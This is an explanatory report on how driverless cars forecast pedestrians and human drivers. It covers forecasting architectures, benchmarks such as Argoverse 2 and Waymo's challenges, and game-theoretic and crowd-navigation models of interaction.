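# Predicting what pedestrians and human drivers will do: why it is hard for driverless cars, and how forecasts are tested

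## What a driverless car must forecast, and how forecasting models work

Motion forecasting, which many papers call trajectory prediction, means estimating where the people and vehicles around a car will be over the next few seconds. A driverless car drives itself, at least within a permitted area, with no human ready to take over. SAE International, an engineering body, puts such cars at Level 4 or 5 on its 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless robotaxis in several American cities, and its cars had covered more than 200 million miles by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

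People's behavior is hard to forecast mainly because its causes can't be observed directly. A car's sensors can measure a pedestrian's position, speed and perhaps the direction she is facing, but not whether she wants to cross or has noticed the car. Pedestrians and drivers also negotiate who goes first, often only by slightly changing speed, and a driverless car takes part in this negotiation whether or not its designers planned for it. Researchers test forecasts against recorded traffic, in simulators and, less directly, through crash records from public roads, and the results sometimes conflict.

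### From sensors to a planned path

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h on a road where traffic keeps to the right. Ahead, a pedestrian stands at the kerb beside a crossing. At a junction just beyond the crossing, an oncoming car waits to turn left across the driverless car's lane. The driverless car is the ego vehicle, the one making the forecast. The pedestrian and the other driver are road users, the people whose behaviour it has to forecast.

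A driverless car first senses its surroundings. Waymo's cars use lidar, which measures shape and distance with laser light; cameras, which pick up colours and signs; and radar, which measures speed and works through rain and fog. Tracking software then sorts the raw readings into objects and links each object from one moment to the next. It represents a pedestrian as a track, a list of her past positions, headings and speeds, with the dimensions of a box drawn around her. The forecaster uses the tracks, a map and the state of the traffic lights to produce one or more future paths for each road user, usually with probabilities. Finally, the planner compares the paths the car could take and discards those that might end in a collision, as *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes.

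Engineers have traditionally built these stages as separate modules, because each then has a clear job and faults are easier to locate. But Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a forecasting module can produce forecasts that the planner cannot use well, and that each hand-over between modules discards information from the sensors. For example, once the pedestrian is represented as a box with a position, a heading and a speed, no later stage can tell that she has just looked up from her phone.

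End-to-end systems address this problem by training the stages together. UniAD, a 2023 system now mainly of historical interest, combined detection, tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning in one network. During training, the error in the final driving plan passes back through the forecasting layers to the detection layers, so the whole network adjusts to improve the plan. The network still produces forecasts as an intermediate step.

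Waymo's cars use a related design. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model with two input stages. One quickly fuses camera, lidar and radar data. The other is a vision-language model, trained on images and text, that handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road. Both feed a decoder that forecasts what other road users will do and proposes the car's own path, and engineers can train the whole system end to end. Abdel Madjid and colleagues had classed Waymo's system as modular, but this newer account makes that classification out of date. The model also outputs explicit objects and road features, and a separate on-board layer checks every proposed path against them. Waymo rejects the purest end-to-end design, which turns camera pixels directly into steering commands, arguing that engineers could not trace its failures.

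### Intention, action and path

A forecast can predict a pedestrian's intention, action or path. Her intention is what she wants to do, such as cross the road or wait for a bus. Her action is what she will do, such as step off the kerb or stay on it. Her path is the sequence of positions she will pass through, for example, one every half second.

A road user's intention does not determine their path. A pedestrian may spend a full minute wanting to cross but never step out because the traffic does not let up. The waiting driver's intention is hardly in doubt, since the car stands at the junction with its indicator on, but nobody outside the car can tell whether the driver will go before or after the ego vehicle arrives. A correct forecast of intention alone would be nearly useless here, because the planner needs times and places, which only a path contains.

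Researchers have forecast intentions and paths both separately and together. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) reviews work on motorway lane changes, including several models from 2018 that first assigned probabilities to manoeuvres and then forecast a path for each one. In that literature, "intention" often means the manoeuvre a driver is about to begin, which is closer to an action. This loose usage matters when comparing results, because recognising a lane change already under way is easier than forecasting a pedestrian's decision before she has moved.

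### Why seconds matter

Suppose a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs half a second to detect a danger and get its brakes working, and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s². It covers 6.9 m in that half second and another 13.8 m while braking (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), so it needs about 21 m and 2.5 s to stop. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 3.5 m, roughly the width of a lane.

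If a pedestrian steps off the kerb when the car is 15 m away, a car that reacts only to the step will still be doing about 32 km/h when it reaches the crossing. If a forecast had started the same response one second earlier, the car would have had 13.9 m more and would have stopped 8 m before the crossing. Each tenth of a second of delay in responding adds 1.4 m to the distance the car needs to stop. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov said that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car.

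Hard braking is for emergencies. A gentle stop at 2 m/s², which passengers would barely notice, takes about 55 m and 7.4 s from the same speed. To drive smoothly, a car therefore needs forecasts with a horizon (the number of seconds a forecast reaches ahead) well beyond the 2.5 s of the emergency stop. Research forecasts usually reach that far. In Argoverse 2, a public dataset from six cities, models get 5 s of past motion and forecast the next 6 s. In Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, a public challenge, they get 1 s of past motion for up to eight road users and forecast the next 8 s. Forecasts become less certain as the horizon grows. Half a second from now, the pedestrian will almost certainly be within a step of where she is, but in eight seconds she may be on the far pavement or still at the kerb.

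### Separate and joint forecasts

Because of that uncertainty, modern forecasters produce multi-future forecasts, which list several possible paths, usually each with a probability. With more than one road user there is then a choice. A separate forecast treats each road user alone. A joint forecast gives futures for several road users that fit together. Papers usually call the separate kind "marginal", the term in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which notes that separate forecasts have been more popular in competitions but that newer ones add joint tasks. (Some papers also use "joint" for a model that outputs both an intention and a path for one vehicle, which is a different thing.)

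In the street scene, suppose the pedestrian steps out half the time and the driver turns half the time (the numbers here are invented). Two separate forecasts would give those probabilities. But if she steps out, the ego vehicle must stop, which gives the driver a gap, so the two events tend to happen together. Perhaps both happen 45% of the time, neither happens 45% of the time, and each happens without the other 5% of the time. A planner that multiplies the separate probabilities gets 25% for every combination. It then rates the chance that the driver turns while the pedestrian stays put five times too high, so when she stays put, the car brakes for a turn that is unlikely to happen.

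### Constant velocity

The simplest forecasting method assumes that each road user will keep its current speed and direction. If a road user is at position *p* with velocity *v*, the forecast position after *t* seconds is *p* + *vt*. This method produces a single path and needs no training. It is hard to beat for forecasting a car's position one second ahead in free-flowing traffic.

The constant-velocity model fails in the street scene. Both road users are standing still, so it predicts that they will be in the same places eight seconds from now and gives no other possibility. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) traces the field's move from early physics-based methods like this one to models that learn from data. Constant velocity is still used as a baseline that a more elaborate model ought to beat.

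### Networks that score several candidate paths

Early neural forecasters drew the scene as an overhead picture and ran an image-recognition network on it, or used recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next. From about 2020, researchers switched to feeding in lanes and tracks directly as connected line segments, which takes less computation and loses less detail. The family of models that grew out of this approach, whose past landmarks include MTR (2022) and QCNet (2023), dominated the field before 2025 and is still in active development.

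*Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design. An encoder turns the map and all the tracks into a set of vectors that summarise the scene. A decoder starts from a fixed number of further vectors, typically six, and combines each with the scene summary. A small output network then converts each result into a path and a confidence score. For the pedestrian, the six forecasts might include waiting, walking across, running across and walking along the kerb.

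Training is difficult because every recorded scene has only one ending. If the recorded pedestrian waited, nobody knows what else she might have done. The usual remedy is winner-takes-all training, which moves only the candidate closest to the recorded path even closer to it, raises that candidate's confidence and lowers the others'. Over millions of scenes, different candidates should specialise in different behaviours. Adjusting all six towards the recorded path would make them all the same.

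In practice, several candidates often settle on near-copies of the likeliest path, with confidence scores that are hard to tell apart, a failure known as mode collapse. Some models generate a large pool of candidates and prune it with hand-written rules, which need retuning for new settings. Zhou and colleagues instead condition each candidate on the ones before it and reward the earliest that comes close enough to the recorded path, so later candidates are free to cover other possibilities. In their test on Waymo's validation data, this reward raised mean average precision, a score that depends on how well the confidence scores rank the candidates, from 0.409 to 0.420. It also increased average path error by about 1.4 cm. The gain is modest, but a planner relies on that ranking to choose which possible futures to plan for.

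### Joint models

A joint model can use much the same machinery, but each of its six candidates is a future for the whole scene, with a path for every road user and a single confidence. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* challenge uses this format. Entrants get 1 s of past motion and forecast the next 8 s for two interacting road users, with up to six joint futures. Building joint futures from separate forecasts quickly becomes impractical as the number of road users grows. Six paths each for eight road users make about 1.7 million combinations, and in many of them road users pass through each other.

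Training again picks a winner, now the scene future whose paths, taken together, are closest to what everyone did. This makes the shortage of examples worse, because one candidate has to be right about the pedestrian and the driver at once. Wang, Pan and Liu (2026), in *IMR*, found that training only on scene-level winners caused mode collapse, while picking a winner for each road user kept variety but lost accuracy, so they trained on a weighted sum of the two objectives. Their entry ranked first on Argoverse 2's multi-agent benchmark, but it merged the output of ten separately trained models, and they acknowledge that their decoder needs too much computation to run easily in real time.

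### Models that generate motion one token at a time

Language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. A model can forecast motion the same way. MotionLM, a Waymo model from 2023, established the approach. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applied it at a much larger scale, using 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers.

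The model takes the usual 5 s of tracks, road layout and traffic lights as input. It outputs a string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each standing for a small displacement seen from above. Each displacement is coded relative to the previous step, so one token means "carry on at the same velocity", which is what the constant-velocity model always predicts. The model forecasts 11 s of motion for eight road users with 176 tokens, one for each road user at each of 22 half-second steps.

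At every step the model gives a probability to each possible token for each road user, given the scene and everyone's tokens so far. A program randomly draws one token per road user according to those probabilities, adds them to the string, and repeats. In the street scene, one run might draw a step off the kerb for the pedestrian, and the driver's next probabilities would then take that step into account. The forecast is therefore joint, except that draws within the same half second are independent, so two people who start moving at the same instant cannot adjust to each other until the next step.

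Each run of the model yields one future for the whole scene. To forecast several possible futures, Baniodeh and colleagues ran the model 64 times and grouped the results into 12 representative paths per road user.

The model is trained with cross-entropy, the same objective language models use. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that matches the recorded motion. When the recorded pedestrian stepped out, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave that a 50% probability and 2.3 if it gave it 10%. If pedestrians step out in 300 of 1,000 similar scenes, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives stepping out a 30% probability, so it doesn't have to choose a single outcome.

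A model that forecasts motion step by step receives the true earlier motion at each step during training, but in use it receives its own output. Over repeated steps, small errors can carry it into situations that the training data never contained. CATK, a version of the 2024 token model SMART, counters this with further training on its own generated futures, which are kept close to the recorded ones.

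Larger models also make better forecasts. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models of different sizes and found that both forecasts and driving in simulation improved steadily with computing power. For a given amount of training computation, the best forecasting model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which makes it easier to fit into a car.

### Which family leads in 2025 and 2026

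It depends on the task, and the margins are mostly thin.

The leading networks for jointly forecasting interacting road users score candidate futures for the whole scene. The joint version of Zhou and colleagues' model won Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge. The closest of its six forecasts had an end-point error of 1.69 m, compared with 2.09 m for the next-best model in their comparison. The winning model's candidates form a sequence of alternative futures, not of steps in time, so it belongs with the networks that score candidates. Waymo held no formal contests in 2026, though its leaderboards remain open (Waymo's *Challenges*).

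Token models are slightly ahead at simulating realistic traffic, but the lead is too small to support a firm ranking. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports realism scores on Waymo's benchmark of 0.7687 for CATK, 0.7688 for CATK with the paper's extra training, and 0.7684 for the nearest rival.

When each road user is forecast separately, models that build a path piece by piece and models that score candidate paths get similar results. Some recent piece-by-piece models, including DONUT (2025) and *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026), do not use a fixed vocabulary of tokens. MoCAR represents each 1.5 s of motion as a short list of continuous numbers and updates the surrounding lanes and neighbours after each piece, since a car halfway through a turn has different lanes ahead of it. On Argoverse 2, excluding entries that merge several models, the nearest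 of six forecast end points misses the true one by an average of 1.17 m for MoCAR, 1.16 m for DONUT and 1.17 m for DeMo, a candidate-scoring network from 2024. The end point of DeMo's single most confident path is more accurate, with an average error of 3.74 m against just over 4 m for both newer models.

The piecewise models seem to forecast turns more accurately. Where the recorded road user turned by at least 45 degrees, MoCAR's error was 1.99 m, compared with 2.37 m for the older QCNet. But the piecewise models are slower: on the same graphics card, MoCAR took 67 ms per scene and DONUT 127 ms, compared with 36 ms for QCNet. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.3 m in the extra time DONUT takes compared with QCNet.

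The models that run in commercial cars are harder to identify, as Abdel Madjid and colleagues note of the industry generally. Waymo's published research favours token models, and the slides in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) show a "generative world decoder" whose outputs include both driving actions and forecasts of other road users. That fits a token model, but a decoder that scores candidate paths could carry the same label.

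## Theory: hidden intentions, several possible futures and mutual influence

Even good models on Argoverse 2 are off by almost 4 m at 6 s ahead when limited to a single predicted path. Some of that error will probably go away with more data and larger networks, since Baniodeh and colleagues' forecasts kept improving as their models grew. But there are three reasons to think some of it will remain. People's goals are hidden, and the same movement fits several goals. A single best guess can be a path that nobody takes. And each person's next move depends on what everyone else does, including the car making the forecast.

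The third argument matters most for how a car should drive, and researchers have built a family of mathematical models around it. The models differ mostly in their assumptions about how rational people are.

### Hidden goals

A pedestrian standing at the kerb may want to cross, or she may be waiting for a bus. Suppose the car's software starts out treating the two as equally likely, and that people who want to cross stand still for the next two seconds 60% of the time, while people waiting for a bus do so 90% of the time (these numbers are invented). If she stands still, the chance that she wants to cross falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 40% by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. Then she moves up to the edge of the kerb, which people who want to cross do three times as often as people waiting for a bus, and the chance rises to 67%. At 50 km/h the car travels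 28 m during the two seconds she stands still, and its estimate of what she wants is still only moderately certain.

Other people on the street can't read a pedestrian's intentions much better than a driverless car can. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) describes a pedestrian who walks towards a road while looking at her phone. The driver of an approaching car thinks they are obviously about to want the same space. The pedestrian hasn't seen the car, so for her there is no conflict. A bystander who believes that she has seen the car and will stop sees only a possible conflict. All three readings fit the same movements, and only someone with access to both people's minds could say which is right.

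One way to handle hidden goals is to list them. For a robot in a university cafeteria, Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, found the spots where people linger, such as the pizza counter and the soda fountain, and estimated from recordings how often people go between them and how long they take. His software generated many possible sequences of stops for each person and gave more weight to those that matched the person's walk so far. This works in a room with a dozen destinations and months of recordings, but on a street a pedestrian could be heading for any door, bus stop or parked car.

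Pedestrians can reveal their goals by leaning forward, putting a foot on the road, changing their walking speed or looking at the car, according to Markkula and colleagues' survey of earlier studies. But many of these cues come late, and a look at the car is ambiguous. The pedestrian may be checking whether it is safe to go, or showing the driver that she has seen the car and will wait.

Most current networks predict a set of possible paths directly from past motion, without needing to identify the person's goal. But uncertainty about the goal still spreads the forecast over different paths. If 40% of pedestrians who look identical to the sensors go on to cross, the best possible forecast for each is a 40% chance of crossing, however large the network. Only new information, such as a camera image that shows where a pedestrian is looking, can improve on it.

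A pedestrian may also have no settled goal for the car to infer. Someone who would like to cross, but not urgently, may decide only after seeing what the car does.

### The average of two futures

Suppose a car at (0, 0) is heading for a junction. In a few seconds it is equally likely to have gone straight on to (0, 40) or turned left to (−20, 20), with coordinates in metres. A model must predict a single point, and its score is the squared distance between that point and where the car ends up. The prediction with the lowest expected score is (−10, 30), halfway between the two possible endpoints, even though the car will not end up there in either case.

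Call the two end points *a* and *b*, their midpoint *m* and the guess *g*. The average squared error is

½|*g* − *a*|² + ½|*g* − *b*|² = |*g* − *m*|² + ¼|*a* − *b*|².

The last term is always 200 m², whatever the guess, because the end points are 28.3 m apart. The model can shrink only the other term, which it does by guessing the midpoint, (−10, 30). That point is 14.1 m from both real possibilities, and it probably lies on the pavement at the corner. Guessing "straight on" would be exactly right half the time and 28.3 m out the other half, for an average squared error of 400 m². The midpoint's average squared error is only 200 m², so it scores better even though it is never right.

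Scoring by plain distance instead of squared distance only partly helps. When the two futures are equally likely, every point on the line between the two end points, including the end points themselves, has the same average error, 14.1 m. If going straight has a probability of 60%, the best guess under squared distance is (−8, 32), which is still on neither path. Under plain distance it is (0, 40), which is a possible future position, but the forecast then leaves out the 40% chance of a turn.

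The argument against averaging applies only once the possible futures have separated into distinct groups, which takes a longer horizon or a decision point such as a junction. Over the next half second, a car's possible positions lie close together, so their average is a good forecast.

The main reply to the averaging argument is to forecast several possible futures, and it mostly succeeds. A model that gives 50% to each end point provides a complete forecast for this car. Averaging is therefore a decisive argument against single-path models trained on squared error but a weak one against modern forecasters, except that they tend to use several of their six candidates for the same future.

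But the car still has to drive one path. Planning only for the most likely future would be reckless because some mistakes do far more harm than others. Even if a pedestrian is 95% likely to stay put, the car should account for the 5% chance that they won't. However, guarding against every predicted future can leave the car with nowhere to go when enough people are around.

### What counts as an interaction

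Road users also react to the car that is trying to predict them, which the discussion so far has left out. Markkula and colleagues found that safety engineers, game theorists, sociologists and linguists all used the word "interaction" differently, so they tried to define it. Their definition starts from the space-sharing conflict, a situation from which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future. An interaction is a situation in which the behaviour of at least two road users can be interpreted as influenced by such a conflict.

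The definition requires at least two road users to adapt to each other. If a pedestrian waits for a car to pass and the driver goes by without slowing or paying her any attention, only she has adapted, so there was no interaction. It would be an interaction if he had seen her and deliberately looked away to show that he wouldn't stop. The definition depends on what an observer could infer because nobody has an objective way to check what a road user intended.

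Markkula and colleagues then sort what people do in these conflicts into seven types. Six combine a task (moving or perceiving) with an effect (doing the task, signalling about it, or requesting it of others).

| Type of behaviour | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Movement-achieving | Moves the road user, or keeps them still | Walking across the road |
| Movement-signalling | Gives information about how the road user intends to move | Slowing down early; using an indicator |
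| Movement-requesting | Gives information about how the road user wants others to move | Waving someone across; driving close behind a slow car |
| Perception-achieving | Affects what the road user can perceive | Turning the head; edging forward for a better view |
| Perception-signalling | Gives information about what the road user perceives | A driver's face turned towards a pedestrian |
| Perception-requesting | Gives information about what the road user wants others to notice | Seeking eye contact; sounding a siren |
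| Appreciation-signalling | Gives information about approval or annoyance | Raising a hand in thanks; honking |

One behaviour can belong to several types at once. A driver who slows down early both carries out a movement and signals it, so the slowing is implicit communication. A wave or a flash of the headlights is explicit communication because it doesn't change the sender's own movement. A driverless car lacks one channel that human drivers have. Its sensors usually don't turn towards what they detect, so people outside can't tell whether it has noticed them.

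Other researchers use the word more loosely. Crosato, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, also count a driver who takes into account the indicator of a car in another lane, even though no conflict is coming. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) reviews evidence that drivers tend to copy those around them, which links their paths without any negotiation. The narrow definition excludes both cases but keeps those where a bad forecast ends in a collision or a standoff.

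The taxonomy lists what a road user might do in a conflict, but it can't predict which of these things a given person will choose. To predict that, researchers have mostly turned to game theory.

### A game of chicken

In game theory, each player's result depends on what both players choose. For example, when a car and a pedestrian reach a crossing together, each can go or yield. If one goes and the other yields, the one who goes gets no penalty and the one who yields gets a penalty of 1 for the delay. If both yield, each gets a penalty of 2, because both have lost time and still have to decide who goes first. If both go, they collide, and each gets a penalty of 100. The table lists the car's penalty first.

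| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | 100, 100 | 0, 1 |
| **Car yields** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. This game has three equilibria. In the first, the car always goes and the pedestrian always yields. In the second, the pedestrian always goes and the car always yields. In the third, the mixed equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that make going and yielding equally good for the other side on average.

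To find those probabilities, let *p* be the chance that the pedestrian goes. The car's average loss is 100*p* if it goes and 1 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 − *p* if it yields. These losses are equal when *p* = 2/101, or about 2%. The game is symmetrical, so the car also goes about 2% of the time. Both sides then yield in 96% of encounters and collide in about one in 2,550, and each has an average loss of 1.98. When one side always goes and the other yields, their combined loss is only 1.

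The mixed equilibrium is a poor forecast of what people do, since real encounters don't end in mutual waiting 96% of the time. It also responds implausibly to changes in harm. If the harm of a collision to the pedestrian is set at 10,000 instead of 100, which is closer to the truth, her probability of going stays at 2% because it depends only on the car's payoffs. The car's probability of going falls to 0.02%. Hardly anyone would expect a pedestrian facing a hundred times the harm to be just as likely to go.

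The two lopsided equilibria look more like real traffic. But the game gives no reason to expect one over the other, so a forecaster needs outside information, such as the priority rules, local custom or who got there first. Field observation is needed to find out how far people follow such rules.

These game-theoretic models assume that each side knows its own costs and the other's, works out the equilibrium, and trusts the other side to do the same. Early games of motorway merging made similar assumptions. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (2020) notes that a merging model by Kita gives both drivers perfect information, and that real drivers don't get their information that way. Researchers still use this approach, but they have made the costs reflect human preferences more closely. Wang, Wang and He (2026), in *Risk appetite-enhanced game-theoretic approach for modelling mandatory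 lane-changing behaviour*, include drivers' appetite for risk in the payoffs and treat losses of safety differently from gains in time.

### Cars that always yield

If the pedestrian knows that the car will always yield, she loses 0 by going and 2 by waiting, so she always goes and the car always waits.

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Adam Millard-Ball, a planning scholar then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, applies this result to the future of cities. Millard-Ball explains that pedestrians today usually give way even where they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere. If the game assigns the pedestrian a loss of 10,000 for a collision, a 1 in 5,000 chance that the driver won't stop is enough to keep her on the kerb. A driverless car that is never drunk and always obeys the law removes that doubt,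 so she can cross "with impunity". Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane for the same reason, and driverless cars might cut in front of one another. City traffic would slow down, and planners would have to choose between fencing pedestrians in and giving them the streets. The piece condenses Millard-Ball's journal article, *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, which was available in 2016 and appeared in print in 2018.

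Some coverage presented Millard-Ball's model with more confidence than he did. According to an article in Scientific American, pedestrians would certainly adapt their behaviour and traffic might become chaotic. Millard-Ball told the mapping company HERE, in *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, that the model is "certainly not a prediction", since several outcomes are possible. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, he had not yet tested the theory himself.

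Millard-Ball limits the argument to cases where the car has room to stop, which at 50 km/h means about 21 m. The prediction therefore applies best to slow streets with clear views.

The game also leaves out the social and legal penalties for stepping in front of a car with priority. Suppose embarrassment or the risk of a fine lowers the pedestrian's payoff from doing so by 3. Going now is then worse for her than waiting, so she stays on the kerb even though she knows that the car would stop. This is still rational choice theory, with more penalties included in the payoffs. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* describes a virtual-reality experiment built on this idea. Participants delivered pizzas on foot through simulated traffic, and the researchers varied whether the cars were automated, how urgent the delivery was, and what kind of social control was present, including other people's behaviour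 and formal enforcement.

The car that always yields loses 1 per encounter, compared with an average of 1.98 in the mixed equilibrium, because its predictability prevents standoffs. But it loses 10 if ten pedestrians cross in a row, and nothing in the game stops more from crossing.

### The freezing robot

A cautious vehicle can get stuck even if nobody is trying to take advantage of it. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described this in 2010 as the freezing robot problem. A robot crossing a crowded room forecasts each person's movement separately, marks every place where someone might be, and looks for a way through what is left. The further ahead it forecasts, the larger the marked areas become, and a few seconds ahead they can cover the whole room. The robot then stops or makes a long and sometimes dangerous detour.

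Trautman argues that sharper forecasts can't solve the problem in a dense crowd, though many engineers blamed the spread and tried to reduce it. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person would walk, every path would use up part of a floor of fixed size, so as the number of people grew, even the best path through would get worse without limit. Uncertainty makes this worse because it spreads each person's predicted position over more of the floor. Even a sparse crowd can cause trouble if people walk shoulder to shoulder. In one cafeteria run, a robot that didn't expect anyone to make room for it hit a wall while trying to get out of the way.

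Trautman's argument that a robot can fail even with perfect forecasts depends on what "perfect" means. Here it means that the robot knows each person's path and treats it as fixed, whatever the robot does. A truly perfect forecast would include the gap that two people open when they see the robot coming. The argument is therefore a convincing one against forecasts that leave out the robot's effect on people. The same thing can happen on roads. If every driver on a packed motorway simply carries on, a gap long enough for a joining car may never appear, and human drivers get in because someone eases off.

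Trautman's remedy is to forecast the robot along with everyone else. His model starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot, multiplies them together, and then multiplies the result by a factor for each pair at each moment:

1 − *α* exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²),

where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the size of the safety margin, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how strong the effect is. With *α* at 0.99, a future in which two people occupy the same spot keeps only 1% of its weight. At a distance of *h* it keeps 40%, and at three times *h* almost all of it. What remains likely are the futures in which people bend their paths around one another. The robot finds the likeliest joint future, takes its own next step in it, looks again, and repeats.

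Trautman also considered a simpler model, in which everyone reacts to whatever the robot does, but rejected it because a robot that expects everyone to give way would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. The joint model starts by assuming that people will cooperate, but if a person walks on without making room, the evidence soon outweighs that assumption and the robot goes round them.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, reports 488 runs over about three months in which a robot had to travel 6 m through lunchtime crowds in the cafeteria. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the joint model with several goals per person. At close to one person per square metre, the joint model did about as well as a human steering by remote control. However, an operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot on every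 run, which the researchers say probably influenced the crowd. People also have to notice the robot before they can cooperate with it. The first version was nearly invisible in a crowd, so the team added a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

A robot can also learn to avoid freezing in a crowd without an explicit model of cooperation. In *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error, to train a navigation policy that takes coordination between robot and humans into account. It outperformed earlier methods in simulation and in real crowds. But a slow robot can learn from collisions, at least in simulation, and a misjudged push forward that is a nuisance at walking pace may kill someone at 50 km/h.

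### Planning on other people's reactions

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to driving in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Driverless cars usually forecast where others will go and then stay out of their way, which Sadigh and colleagues say leads to "defensive and opaque behaviors". Their planner instead works out the human driver's best response to each sequence of actions the car could take, using the human's own reward function (a formula that scores how good an outcome is for the driver). It then picks the sequence that is best for the car given that response.

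A car that treats the driver in the next lane as a moving obstacle merges behind, while a car that predicts how that driver will react to it merges ahead, because it expects the driver to brake. In another case, the planner makes the car back up slightly at a junction to get the human to go first. Nobody had programmed this as a signal; the planner selected the manoeuvre because it worked on the simulated human. In a user study, it and similar manoeuvres seemed to change what real people did.

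In this model, the human driver optimises a known reward function and responds to the car's planned actions as if the car had announced them. When Sadigh and colleagues fit the reward function to data, they relax this a little by assuming that people are "noisily optimal", so that better actions are exponentially more likely but worse ones still happen. The model is still close to the one Trautman rejected, because the car moves first and the human adjusts. If the car merges ahead of a driver who is looking at the radio, the driver won't brake as the car's plan requires. The approach seems safest when the car checks, before it commits to a manoeuvre, that the driver is responding.

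In a companion paper, the same group used the car's influence on people to infer their hidden intentions. The planner is rewarded both for making progress and for reducing its uncertainty about the human. For instance, a car might edge towards the next lane and watch whether the driver behind slows down. Passive observation would not have shown whether that driver was willing to let it in.

### Selfish and generous drivers

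If everyone cared only about their own time, an oncoming driver would never slow to let someone turn across his lane. Drivers do this often enough that a forecast has to allow for it. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from social psychology called social value orientation. It is an angle, *φ*, that sets how a person weighs their own reward against somebody else's:

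utility = cos *φ* × (reward to self) + sin *φ* × (reward to other).

A driver at 0° is egoistic and counts only his own reward. At 45° he is prosocial and counts his own and the other's equally, and at 90° he is altruistic and counts only the other's. At −45° he is competitive and gains from the other's loss. In laboratory studies, about 40% of people score as individualistic and about 50% as prosocial.

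The game of chicken shows how the angle affects whether a driver yields. Suppose an oncoming driver believes that the turning car will go if he yields and wait if he doesn't. If he goes, his payoff is 0 and the other car's is −1, so his utility is −sin *φ*. If he yields, the payoffs are reversed and his utility is −cos *φ*. He therefore yields only if his angle is above 45°. But if the turning car has already waited a long time, and its payoff from waiting again is −3, he yields at any angle above about 18°. The same driver can therefore yield on one occasion and not on another, even if his angle hasn't changed.

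To estimate a driver's angle, Schwarting and colleagues' software forecasts a path for each candidate angle and picks the angle whose forecast best fits what the driver does. It then solves for the Nash equilibrium among all the cars, which gives a forecast for the others and a plan for the driverless car. Schwarting's team tested the forecasts on 92 merges recorded on a Los Angeles motorway. Compared with a baseline that treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes, adding the game with purely selfish drivers cut the mean squared error by 5%, giving each driver the best fixed angle cut it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge cut it by 25%.

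The 25% improvement is in squared error, which corresponds to about 13% in typical distance. Most of the gain came from the angle rather than the game, and it is unclear what the angle measures. In one merge, a driver looked egoistic at 2 s, prosocial at 5 s when he dropped back to make a gap, and egoistic again once the other car was in. A personality trait would not normally change that quickly. The angle may instead be a parameter that the software adjusts to match whatever the driver has just started to do. That would still improve forecasts, but it would give the car little information about the driver before he acts.

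Schwarting and colleagues found something similar in a simulated merge. Before the two cars came into conflict, the estimate of the other driver's angle was inaccurate and very uncertain, because a driver's generosity shows only in a conflict. The estimate converged on the true value only as the merging car neared the end of its lane, and it drifted away from it again afterwards.

### People who reason less than perfectly

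Social value orientation changes what people want and leaves them excellent at getting it. Other models change how well they reason.

Level-*k* models limit how many steps of reasoning people do about each other. *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) uses one to build simulated drivers. A level-0 driver is naive and uncooperative. A level-1 driver chooses the best response to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver chooses the best response to level-1 drivers, and so on. Experiments in economics suggest that people rarely get beyond level 2. In the game of chicken, a level-0 driver goes, a level-1 driver yields because it expects the other to go, and a level-2 driver goes because it expects the other to yield. Two level-1 drivers wait for each other, and two level-2 drivers crash. Both outcomes happen on real roads, although neither is an equilibrium.

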